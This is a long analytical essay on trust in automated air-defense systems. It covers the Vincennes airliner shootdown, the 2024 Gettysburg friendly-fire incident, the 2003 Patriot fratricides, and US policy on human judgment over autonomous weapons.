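Another possible explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate *Sides* was following the same aircraft as 4131, and the *Vincennes* computers switched to that number. At 10:21 a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) draws on Captain Kristen Dotterway's reconstruction, in which the crew asked about 4474, thinking it was still the airliner, and got figures for an aircraft about to land on a carrier.

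Fogarty's timeline gives some support to this. At about 10:22 an operator on *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. One crew member later remembered the airliner being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but the system recorded it at 8,400 feet at that distance. Anyone who read 11,900 feet and then about 9,000, and thought both readings were for one aircraft, would conclude that it was descending. The ship's report after the shooting also gave a speed of 445 knots, when the true figure was about 383. This isn't proof, because the released report doesn't show that the same person saw both sets of figures. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out a mistake over 4474.

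Two Navy medical specialists proposed a psychological explanation they called "scenario fulfillment". They thought that the coordinator, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Some of the testimony was unreliable. One supervisor remembered reading an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. The system did record that reading, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

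The tapes are not enough to decide between these explanations. They are good evidence of what data the computers held and which buttons many operators pressed, but they don't show what anyone read or believed. The investigators could not recover the display data for Rogers, his tactical action officer (who directed the ship's fighting on his behalf) or his senior air-warfare officer, so nobody can say which tracks those three had selected. The list of circuits the ship taped also omits the internal voice circuit that carried the warnings of a descent. Crowe relied on testimony when he placed the first of these warnings only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

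### Did the crew reject what the machine told them?

Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case where bias against automation caused harm. They write that the Navy trains its sailors to prefer human decisions and to expect parts of Aegis to fail. In their account, the system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew "did not seem to recognize the information".

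They are right about the height. The consoles showed the aircraft's altitude, and Crist wrote that the senior air-warfare officer would have seen it was climbing if he had looked once at the console in front of him. This officer, whom Rogers trusted most, passed on the coordinator's reports without checking them.

Aegis never identified Flight 655 as an airliner, so Rogers did not overrule it on that point. Accounts that say he did are wrong, or at least too generous to Aegis. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. It recorded a Mode III code, which airliners use, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, and some flew along civilian air routes. Standing orders in the Gulf required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". After an operator typed in "F-14", the large screen showed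 the aircraft to the officers as an F-14.

There is also little evidence that anyone distrusted the display. The senior air-warfare officer trusted the sailors who reported the descent, saying "I had no reason to doubt them," and in the rush he did not look at the screen. The coordinator is the most likely to have rejected correct output, since he had checked the code himself, but he had also heard of a military code from another device on the ship.

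Fogarty, Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether reading the screen correctly would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Crowe doubted that one fact would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and silent, and a climbing aircraft could still attack. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Aboard *Sides*, an officer tracking the same aircraft judged it no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Other crew members there thought it was an airliner and said so loudly in the combat information center. But *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying toward it.

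### Did the design mislead them?

*Machine Failing* goes further back, to the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was writing the software. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with Aegis's forerunners, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it, but the indicator was left out. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different moments, in their heads or on paper.

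Ding blames the way the Pentagon bought software. RCA wrote all the requirements first and sent them to the Navy, which met with RCA about them once, for a few hours. Designers then built the system in fixed stages, and by the time sailors tried it, changing the basic design was difficult. The sea tests were also unrealistic. Three weeks after the shooting, Congress's auditors reported that crews could often guess when a test attack was coming and from where. The auditors had finished their interviews before the shooting.

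On *Vincennes*, the device that produced the military code did not follow the aircraft its operator had selected, and the computers changed a track number without clearly warning the crew. In the last minute, the officer coordinating the ship's air defense repeatedly pressed the assign and engage buttons, but the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. He had not finished qualifying for the post, so either he or the system could have been at fault for the poor match between them. *Machine Failing* also repeats a *Newsweek* report that the ship's tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

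An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have helped Rogers most, because he was watching the gunboats on a large screen and had only spoken reports about the aircraft. It would have helped the coordinator less, because he had the altitude in front of him. Ding's argument therefore explains why nobody caught the error better than it explains why the error began. It also cannot fully explain why the sailors who did see a climb were not heard. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a new seat and put the unqualified one in the usual seat, which Crist thought had removed a check on the operators' reports.

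### What the Navy changed

Fogarty found that nobody aboard *Vincennes* was culpable and that Aegis had worked as designed. But he recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the manual IFF device follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practice picking out attackers in crowded airspace, with some target drones flying like airliners. After Crowe and the Secretary of Defense tried to follow a reconstruction of the engagement at a mock-up of the system, Crowe asked for the indicator of climb or descent that Jaffe had argued for.

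The recommendation that most influenced research was to study stress in crews who use complex command systems. Crist suggested measuring how people perform under overload in simulated battles. The Navy's main program of this kind was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. By June 1992, researchers usually studied the case in terms of stress, according to the summary of a thesis listed on The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*. The thesis tried to shift attention back to the ship's organization.

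Navy manuals kept telling sailors to be wary of the equipment. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warned IFF might be working badly and advised sending aircraft to look at a silent contact. If there was no time for that, the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy, so doubting the equipment protected a friendly aircraft only when the crew had time to check.

In peacetime, captains generally keep a person involved in the decision to fire, and Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this has become dangerous. *Trust in the Machine* opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea on a destroyer whose captain has turned the Fire Inhibit Switch off, as standard practice requires. A volley of supersonic missiles hits the ship less than five seconds after the alarm reaches the crew, and sinks it. Montgomery argues that sailors who spend years trusting human judgment over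 the machine will struggle to reverse the habit when their lives depend on it. However, an automatic mode can only use the data it has. A mode set to fire on tracks labeled as hostile aircraft closing on the ship would have caused *Vincennes* to shoot down Flight 655 sooner.

### *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters in the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after strikes in Yemen. The Houthi movement there had been firing drones and missiles at American ships for more than a year. The crew of the first jet thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned toward them. They ejected and survived. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of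 chaos* (2025).

The crew of USS *Gettysburg* had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Their equipment was failing, unlike the equipment on *Vincennes*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on IFF displays that were out of date or showed no reply. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

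Several sailors could describe the IFF faults afterward, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know the equipment was not working. The crew of *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and they tagged the two jets "unknown". The investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

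That belief matters because it affects how a crew interprets a track that does not reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 tracks near a ship are friendly aircraft and 10 are missiles, which never reply. If the equipment gets a reply from 99 percent of the friendly aircraft, about 11 tracks will be silent, and 10 of them will be missiles. If it gets a reply from only 80 percent, 28 tracks will be silent, and 18 of them will be friendly. A silent track looks the same on the screen in both cases, so a crew that does not know about the fault may fire when it should hesitate.

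The officers showed automation bias mainly by interpreting a missing reply as if the equipment were working, rather than by following a wrong recommendation. More distrust of IFF and Link 16 would have helped, but a general suspicion of Aegis might have left the ship undefended against real missiles.

People failed as well. The captain knew that strike jets had been reassigned to defend the force, and had called his superiors to object. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough. *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and a military lawyer on the group's staff saw friendly symbols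 marking what the ship had called a missile. For almost five minutes, the group's watch officer still gave no order to hold or cease fire.

The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given the information he had, though they accepted that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Fogarty had been much more lenient with Rogers, who also had bad information and far less time to question it.

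Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had misjudged how much risk had built up in the group, and that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude".

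## Patriot and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, the ground-based air-defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The computer had labeled each aircraft as a missile. Unlike the Navy, which had taught its Aegis sailors to be wary of their equipment, the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust theirs.

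John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives the fullest account of how this came about. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, was an air defense officer in the early 1970s and began studying Patriot late in that decade. He warned the Army about the danger in 1992 and nobody acted on it, so he is not a neutral witness, but official inquiries in Britain and the United States provide a check on much of his account.

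### A firing mode built for nuclear war

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the system's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once a person had given Safeguard the go-ahead, its computers ran most of the battle.

Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard. It would have fought at the edge of space, where there are few harmless objects, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have been a minor worry. Patriot works much lower, in air full of friendly aircraft, where it is far easier to misidentify a track. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. A person might reason that an object descending toward a friendly airfield is probably a friendly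 aircraft coming home, but a program without a rule for that case will apply the rules it has.

Operators could turn the automatic mode on or off, but they had few ways to influence its choices once it was running.

Some people in the Army still wanted automatic to be the normal setting. Hawley's studies in the years before Patriot entered service supported those who disagreed, and the first units received the system in January 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because the Safeguard logic was available and might be useful in a mass attack. This distrust was well calibrated because it applied to one function, for a good reason, and left crews free to rely on the rest of the system.

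### How the Scuds reversed the guidance

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Shooting down a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for a person to approve each step, so the crews switched to automatic mode.

The Army came home convinced that the mode had worked, though the evidence was mixed. By April 1991 scientists were disputing how many Scuds Patriot had hit. One Scud that it failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* explains that the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running so long.

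The war provided even less evidence about friendly aircraft. Hawley heard several stories of close calls in automatic mode, caused by misidentifications, but no crew had shot down a friendly aircraft, and the stories seem to have changed nothing.

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automation in command and control at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defense school. He read the research on how people work with automated machines and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, wrote a paper to focus the discussion, and by his own account "got nowhere". The project ended that year and he moved on. Over the next decade the Army cut the training of Patriot operators and put less experienced crews at the consoles. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official Army guidance described automatic engagement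 as the default.

The Army's confidence in Patriot was understandable in 1992. It had just fought a war with the system, and Hawley's evidence was mainly research on other machines and some secondhand stories. Cutting the training is harder to defend, because even someone who trusted the automatic mode could see that operators would need to know when to stop it.

After the 2003 losses, Hawley gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists then told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The praise is hard to check, because Hawley reported it himself and the laboratory published the paper only in 2005. He claims less for his profession, saying its members can predict what kinds of errors people will make with a machine but not when or how many. The official inquiries support the core of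 his warning.

### The Tornado, March 23

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first loss. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second aircraft in a pair. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet.

A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent the track an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defense, and the inquiry found that the crew had followed those rules.

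Several things could have saved the Tornado:

| What could have helped | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado | Its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit |
| A simpler, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery |
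| Narrower criteria for labeling a track | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have |
| A return route clear of the batteries | The planners had not allowed for where the Patriots were |
| Waiting a little longer | Training had taught crews to react quickly and engage early |

The inquiry counted the lack of unencrypted codes as a contributing factor, although they might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power. No one had noticed the fault. Ground crew had tested the encrypted reply before takeoff and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged nothing wrong. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission.

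The missing reply also misled the crew. The computer had already taken it into account when it labeled the track a missile, but the crew probably saw it as separate confirmation of that label.

The inquiry also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting was risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew. The crew had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms.

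Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's habit of switching Patriot to automatic. That does not quite fit the British summary, which describes a crew deciding to launch. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a misidentified track. Human approval, the intended safeguard, therefore failed at least once because the person approving the shot had only the computer's label to go on.

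### The launchers on standby

Pilots already feared Patriot. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that more than a thousand aircraft a day were flying over Iraq and that one of his top concerns was avoiding American Patriot missiles (UPI, 2003). On April 2 a Patriot shot him down near Karbala as he returned from a mission.

By then commanders had begun to doubt the system too. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, according to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look" before it fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so the computer could choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

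The precaution worked differently in each firing mode:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | The system launches only if a person authorizes it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | The system launches unless a person stops it |

Bringing the launchers to ready is a preparatory step in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it is the last step before a launch if a target is already in the computer.

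On April 2, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries prepared. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired.

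The missile was a PAC-3, the newest type, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

The standby order failed because it did not make anyone examine the track. It delayed the launch until someone changed a setting, which an officer could do for a sensible reason without deciding whether the missile on the screen was real. A more useful check would have required a person to confirm the target, perhaps against another radar's data, as the missile-warning officers did in 1979. But that data would have been hard to get because a Patriot battery in Iraq often had little contact with other sensors, and the battery had far less time than the 1979 officers did.

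Other accounts put more of the decision in human hands. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported a military finding that operators at two Patriot batteries had misidentified the aircraft. A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, holds that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley instead describes a launch that nobody intended. He studied the incident for the Army and explains the mechanism in detail, which is a reason to prefer his version. In both versions nobody challenged a false track, but Hawley's would mean that the crew misunderstood what their own settings would do, while the Center's would mean that they understood the settings and trusted the system's label.

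An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, holding that enough evidence had been available to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and their commanders encouraged. White's father, a combat pilot in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings because the American commander for the region had asked for a review.

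### What the crews were right to trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defense a substantial success. Patriot crews fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

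Patriot had no assigned mission against aircraft in 2003. But in the 30 days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every ballistic missile the crews engaged. If every flight had passed within view of all of the roughly 60 Patriot units, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft. The actual number was lower, but the panel thought it was still in the millions. With an error rate of one in a million, the crews could expect a few friendly aircraft to be mislabeled.

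Patriot could be extremely accurate at identifying aircraft and still be dangerous. Its crews shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

The record also varied by type of label. When the computer reported a ballistic missile and a launcher fired, the missile was real in nine cases out of ten. The only time a crew fired on a reported anti-radiation missile, the target was the Tornado. These numbers are tiny and leave out any false labels that crews rejected, but they still show why it would have been wrong to disbelieve every label. The American duty officers who received missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 could assume that nearly every alarm was false, but a Patriot crew that assumed the same in 2003 would have let the Iraqi missiles through.

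The panel put much of the blame on other parts of the air defense system. Encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The panel also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which never came.

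### The Air Force takes away permission to fire

Patriot units were under the Air Force's operational control. After White's death, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot.

Officers had moved from very high trust to almost none in less than two weeks. The immediate reason was sound, since the batteries had killed three airmen and nobody yet knew exactly why. An American aircraft had also attacked a Patriot battery after its crew mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. But the new rule covered everything Patriot did, including ballistic missile defense, which it was doing well. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule did no harm. Hawley attributes this to luck, and he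 is probably right, because the Air Force could not have known that the last missile had already been fired.

Burnham reported in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, told reporters on April 5 that his forces had taken every measure to avoid such incidents. The inquiries show that this was wrong. Planners had routed the Tornado without considering the Patriot batteries, and in 2005 the Defense Science Board was still asking for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots in 2017.

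### What changed, and what did not

According to Hawley, the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. The Army also added oversight of the decision to fire. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learn to check the computer's labels and confirm or reject them.

A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire, "to reduce the risk of fratricide" (mistakenly shooting one's own or allied forces). Crews can use either manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic.

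Using the manual mode for aircraft is better than either trusting Patriot with everything or forbidding it to fire. But it might not have saved either aircraft, because the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. The manual mode protects a friendly aircraft only if the system recognizes it as an aircraft or an operator is willing and able to question the wrong label.

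Hawley doubts that most operators are able to. By 2017 the Army had added new material to old courses but had not made them much longer. Its personnel system moved people out of the operator's job before they became experts. Training still leaned toward the "rote drills" that the Army's own board had criticized. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the kind of errors seen in 2003.

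Hawley also criticizes the official safeguard, a requirement for "positive human control" similar to the one in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Patriot had operated under this requirement for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice people claimed to meet it by having "a warm body" at the console. Hawley argues that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

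Hawley recommends that crews build trust in the system gradually, through long practice on hard cases. But he also believes that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it fails. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If no amount of training can fix that, longer courses will help less than Hawley hopes, and the Army would do better to limit what the computer may label as a missile and give each battery a second source of information. The British inquiry's criticisms of the broad labeling criteria and the missing communications support these changes.

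Hawley wants to keep automatic mode. He writes that operators who insist on controlling each step could be overwhelmed by a large volley of ballistic missiles, and he treats that as a failure of trust too.

*Machine Failing* explains the 2003 losses much as it explains *Vincennes*, by pointing to users who saw the software too late to change it. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Users' late involvement explains well why operators had so few ways to influence the automatic mode, but it explains less about the Army's later choices about the finished system, such as reversing its guidance after 1991 and shortening the training.

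### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis offer their crews nearly the same settings. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the two to show how an organization can make automation bias more or less likely. They write that the Army taught its crews to engage early and trust Patriot "without question". On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is running automatically.

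The difference may come from habit or from the threats each service expected. The Army's history suggests that threats matter a lot. In 1984, when the Army expected to fight aircraft, its guidance ruled out automatic mode. It adopted automatic mode after fighting Scuds. After the losses of 2003, it returned to manual control for aircraft but kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles. A fixed preference for automation would not explain why the Army changed its practice each time its idea of the target changed.

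The 2002 guidance gave as its reason that a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. A warship also faces fast missiles, but it spends most of its time in peacetime waters among airliners and merchant ships, where firing by mistake is the more likely disaster. The Navy had learned this in 1988, when *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

In Iraq, the Army faced nine ballistic missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights, but its Patriot crews kept working as though a mass missile attack was under way, so the threat alone does not explain how they operated. To adjust, they would have needed narrower labeling criteria and more doubt about any track without an IFF reply, neither of which required new equipment. Habit probably explains why they were slow to change. The Navy also has habits, such as keeping a person in the decision even where missiles might arrive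 within seconds, a practice some of its officers consider dangerous.

It is also unclear whether the Navy's approach is safer. The Navy was the more skeptical service, and the crew of *Gettysburg* made the decision to fire themselves, yet in December 2024 they mistook a Navy jet for a missile and shot it down. As with the Tornado, a missing IFF reply had seemed to be evidence of a threat. Each service has had only a handful of such disasters, under very different conditions, which is far too few to compare their rates. A fair comparison would test both kinds of crew in a simulator with the same mixture of missiles, friendly jets and faulty transponders, and record which targets each got wrong.

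### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has brought new friendly-fire losses, but official statements so far have not identified a cause relevant to systems like Patriot. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the region, announced on March 2 that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three F-15E jets during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

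The command did not specify whether "air defenses" meant a missile battery on the ground or a fighter. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to Janes, a defense publisher, a report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three aircraft was still uncorroborated. If a fighter did it, a pilot chose the targets, and the lessons of Patriot's automatic mode would apply only loosely.

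An American F-16 went down near Oman on December 4, and the pilot was rescued. The US military is investigating possible friendly fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites press reports that investigators' leading theory is that another F-16 shot it down, and that the alternative is an Iranian missile.

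## Rules that keep a human in the decision

Patriot crews were already required to keep "positive human control" over their weapons when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In American military usage, "positive" usually means that nothing happens unless a person acts. Strategic Air Command planned to launch bombers on warning under "positive control", meaning that crews would turn back at a set point unless ordered to continue. By that standard, nobody has positive control of a Patriot in automatic mode, which fires unless somebody stops it. Hawley found that, in practice, the phrase meant little more than having a person at the console.

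The main American rule is now Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text does not mention "positive human control" or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each shot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement is the same in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and its revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies only to the design, but other provisions require commanders and operators to use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war, and require their service to certify that they are trained to do so.

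Neither version explains "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted the omission when the revision came out, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up an old ambiguity. Many governments would prefer a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". American diplomats defended the vaguer wording at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. They had a point, since a crew facing supersonic missiles cannot deliberate like a staff planning an air strike. But the vague wording means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon fails the test.

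Other parts of the directive are more concrete and seem to address things that had already gone wrong. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. In April 2003 an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realizing, by Hawley's account, that the computer would then fire. The system must also give "transparent feedback" on its status, which would have helped the crew of *Gettysburg*, who did not know that their identification equipment was failing. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from the operator.

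The drafters defined minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and added that this does not mean never firing.

### Which weapons need special approval

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. An operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a group. Applied to some simple cases, the definitions work like this:

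| Weapon | Class | Needs senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to find and hit a tank formation that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to hit any tank of a certain model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Battery that fires at incoming missiles unless its crew stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends a ship or base with people on it |

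The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons meet more than one definition, depending on their mode. The 2023 text partly deals with this by treating a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for the review.

Three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs review, once before formal development starts and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that lawyers have examined the design and that it allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review they also check that tests have shown the design does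 both and that somebody will monitor the weapon in use.

The exemption for defenses covers attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. It applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which in military usage includes crewed aircraft. Automatic modes like those of Patriot and Aegis therefore fall largely outside the review, although the requirements on design, testing and training still apply. The drafters exempted the kind of system with the worst public record of killing friendly airmen. That was defensible, because these systems already existed, had crews and were sometimes the only protection against missiles. But the review, the directive's strictest safeguard, would probably not have applied to the systems involved in the 2003 losses.

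The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver provision in the defense act for fiscal 2026.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The reporters saw two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. A third may be that people in the department thought the directive banned autonomous weapons and so did not propose any that needed approval. According to an article in War on the Rocks, whose writer worked in the Pentagon office that produced the directive's 2023 text, many people in the department believed this.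 Lawfare also describes the belief as a widespread mistake.

### Did officers ask for these rules?

Some earlier limits plainly came from officers, such as the Air Force's 2003 order barring Patriot from firing without permission after the second loss. The directive on autonomous weapons came mainly from civilian officials. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger then working in the Pentagon's policy office, led the group that drafted it (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Ashton Carter, a physicist who was deputy secretary of defense, issued it.

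Public pressure does not explain the first version of the directive well. Human Rights Watch published its first major report against "killer robots" on November 19, 2012, and the directive is dated November 21, too soon for a working group to have written it in response. The campaign grew afterward, so it had more chance to influence the revision. But the *War on the Rocks* article attributes the revision to the misunderstandings, advances in AI and the war in Ukraine, where jamming cut drones off from their pilots.

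In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre argues that forces need rules because they want their weapons to work as intended, whether or not autonomy raises a legal or ethical problem. His example is the Patriot missile system, which was taken out of the war in 2003 because of a loss of trust. He also blames slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change for delays in adopting AI. He therefore treats the rules as separate from officers' reluctance, which he wants to reduce.

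Of the three officials who approve a weapon, only the vice chairman is a serving officer. The group that advises them includes lawyers, testers and representatives of the Joint Staff. The directive is best understood as a civilian policy that drew on what the services had learned from accidents, so it is weak evidence of how much the average captain trusts a machine.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

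On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. As of early December, no replacement is publicly known, though the department may have finished one without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available to the public.

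The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes supervision, which may begin only after the machine has acted. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasizes that commanders remain accountable, but the memorandum's sentence on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, not the firing of weapons.

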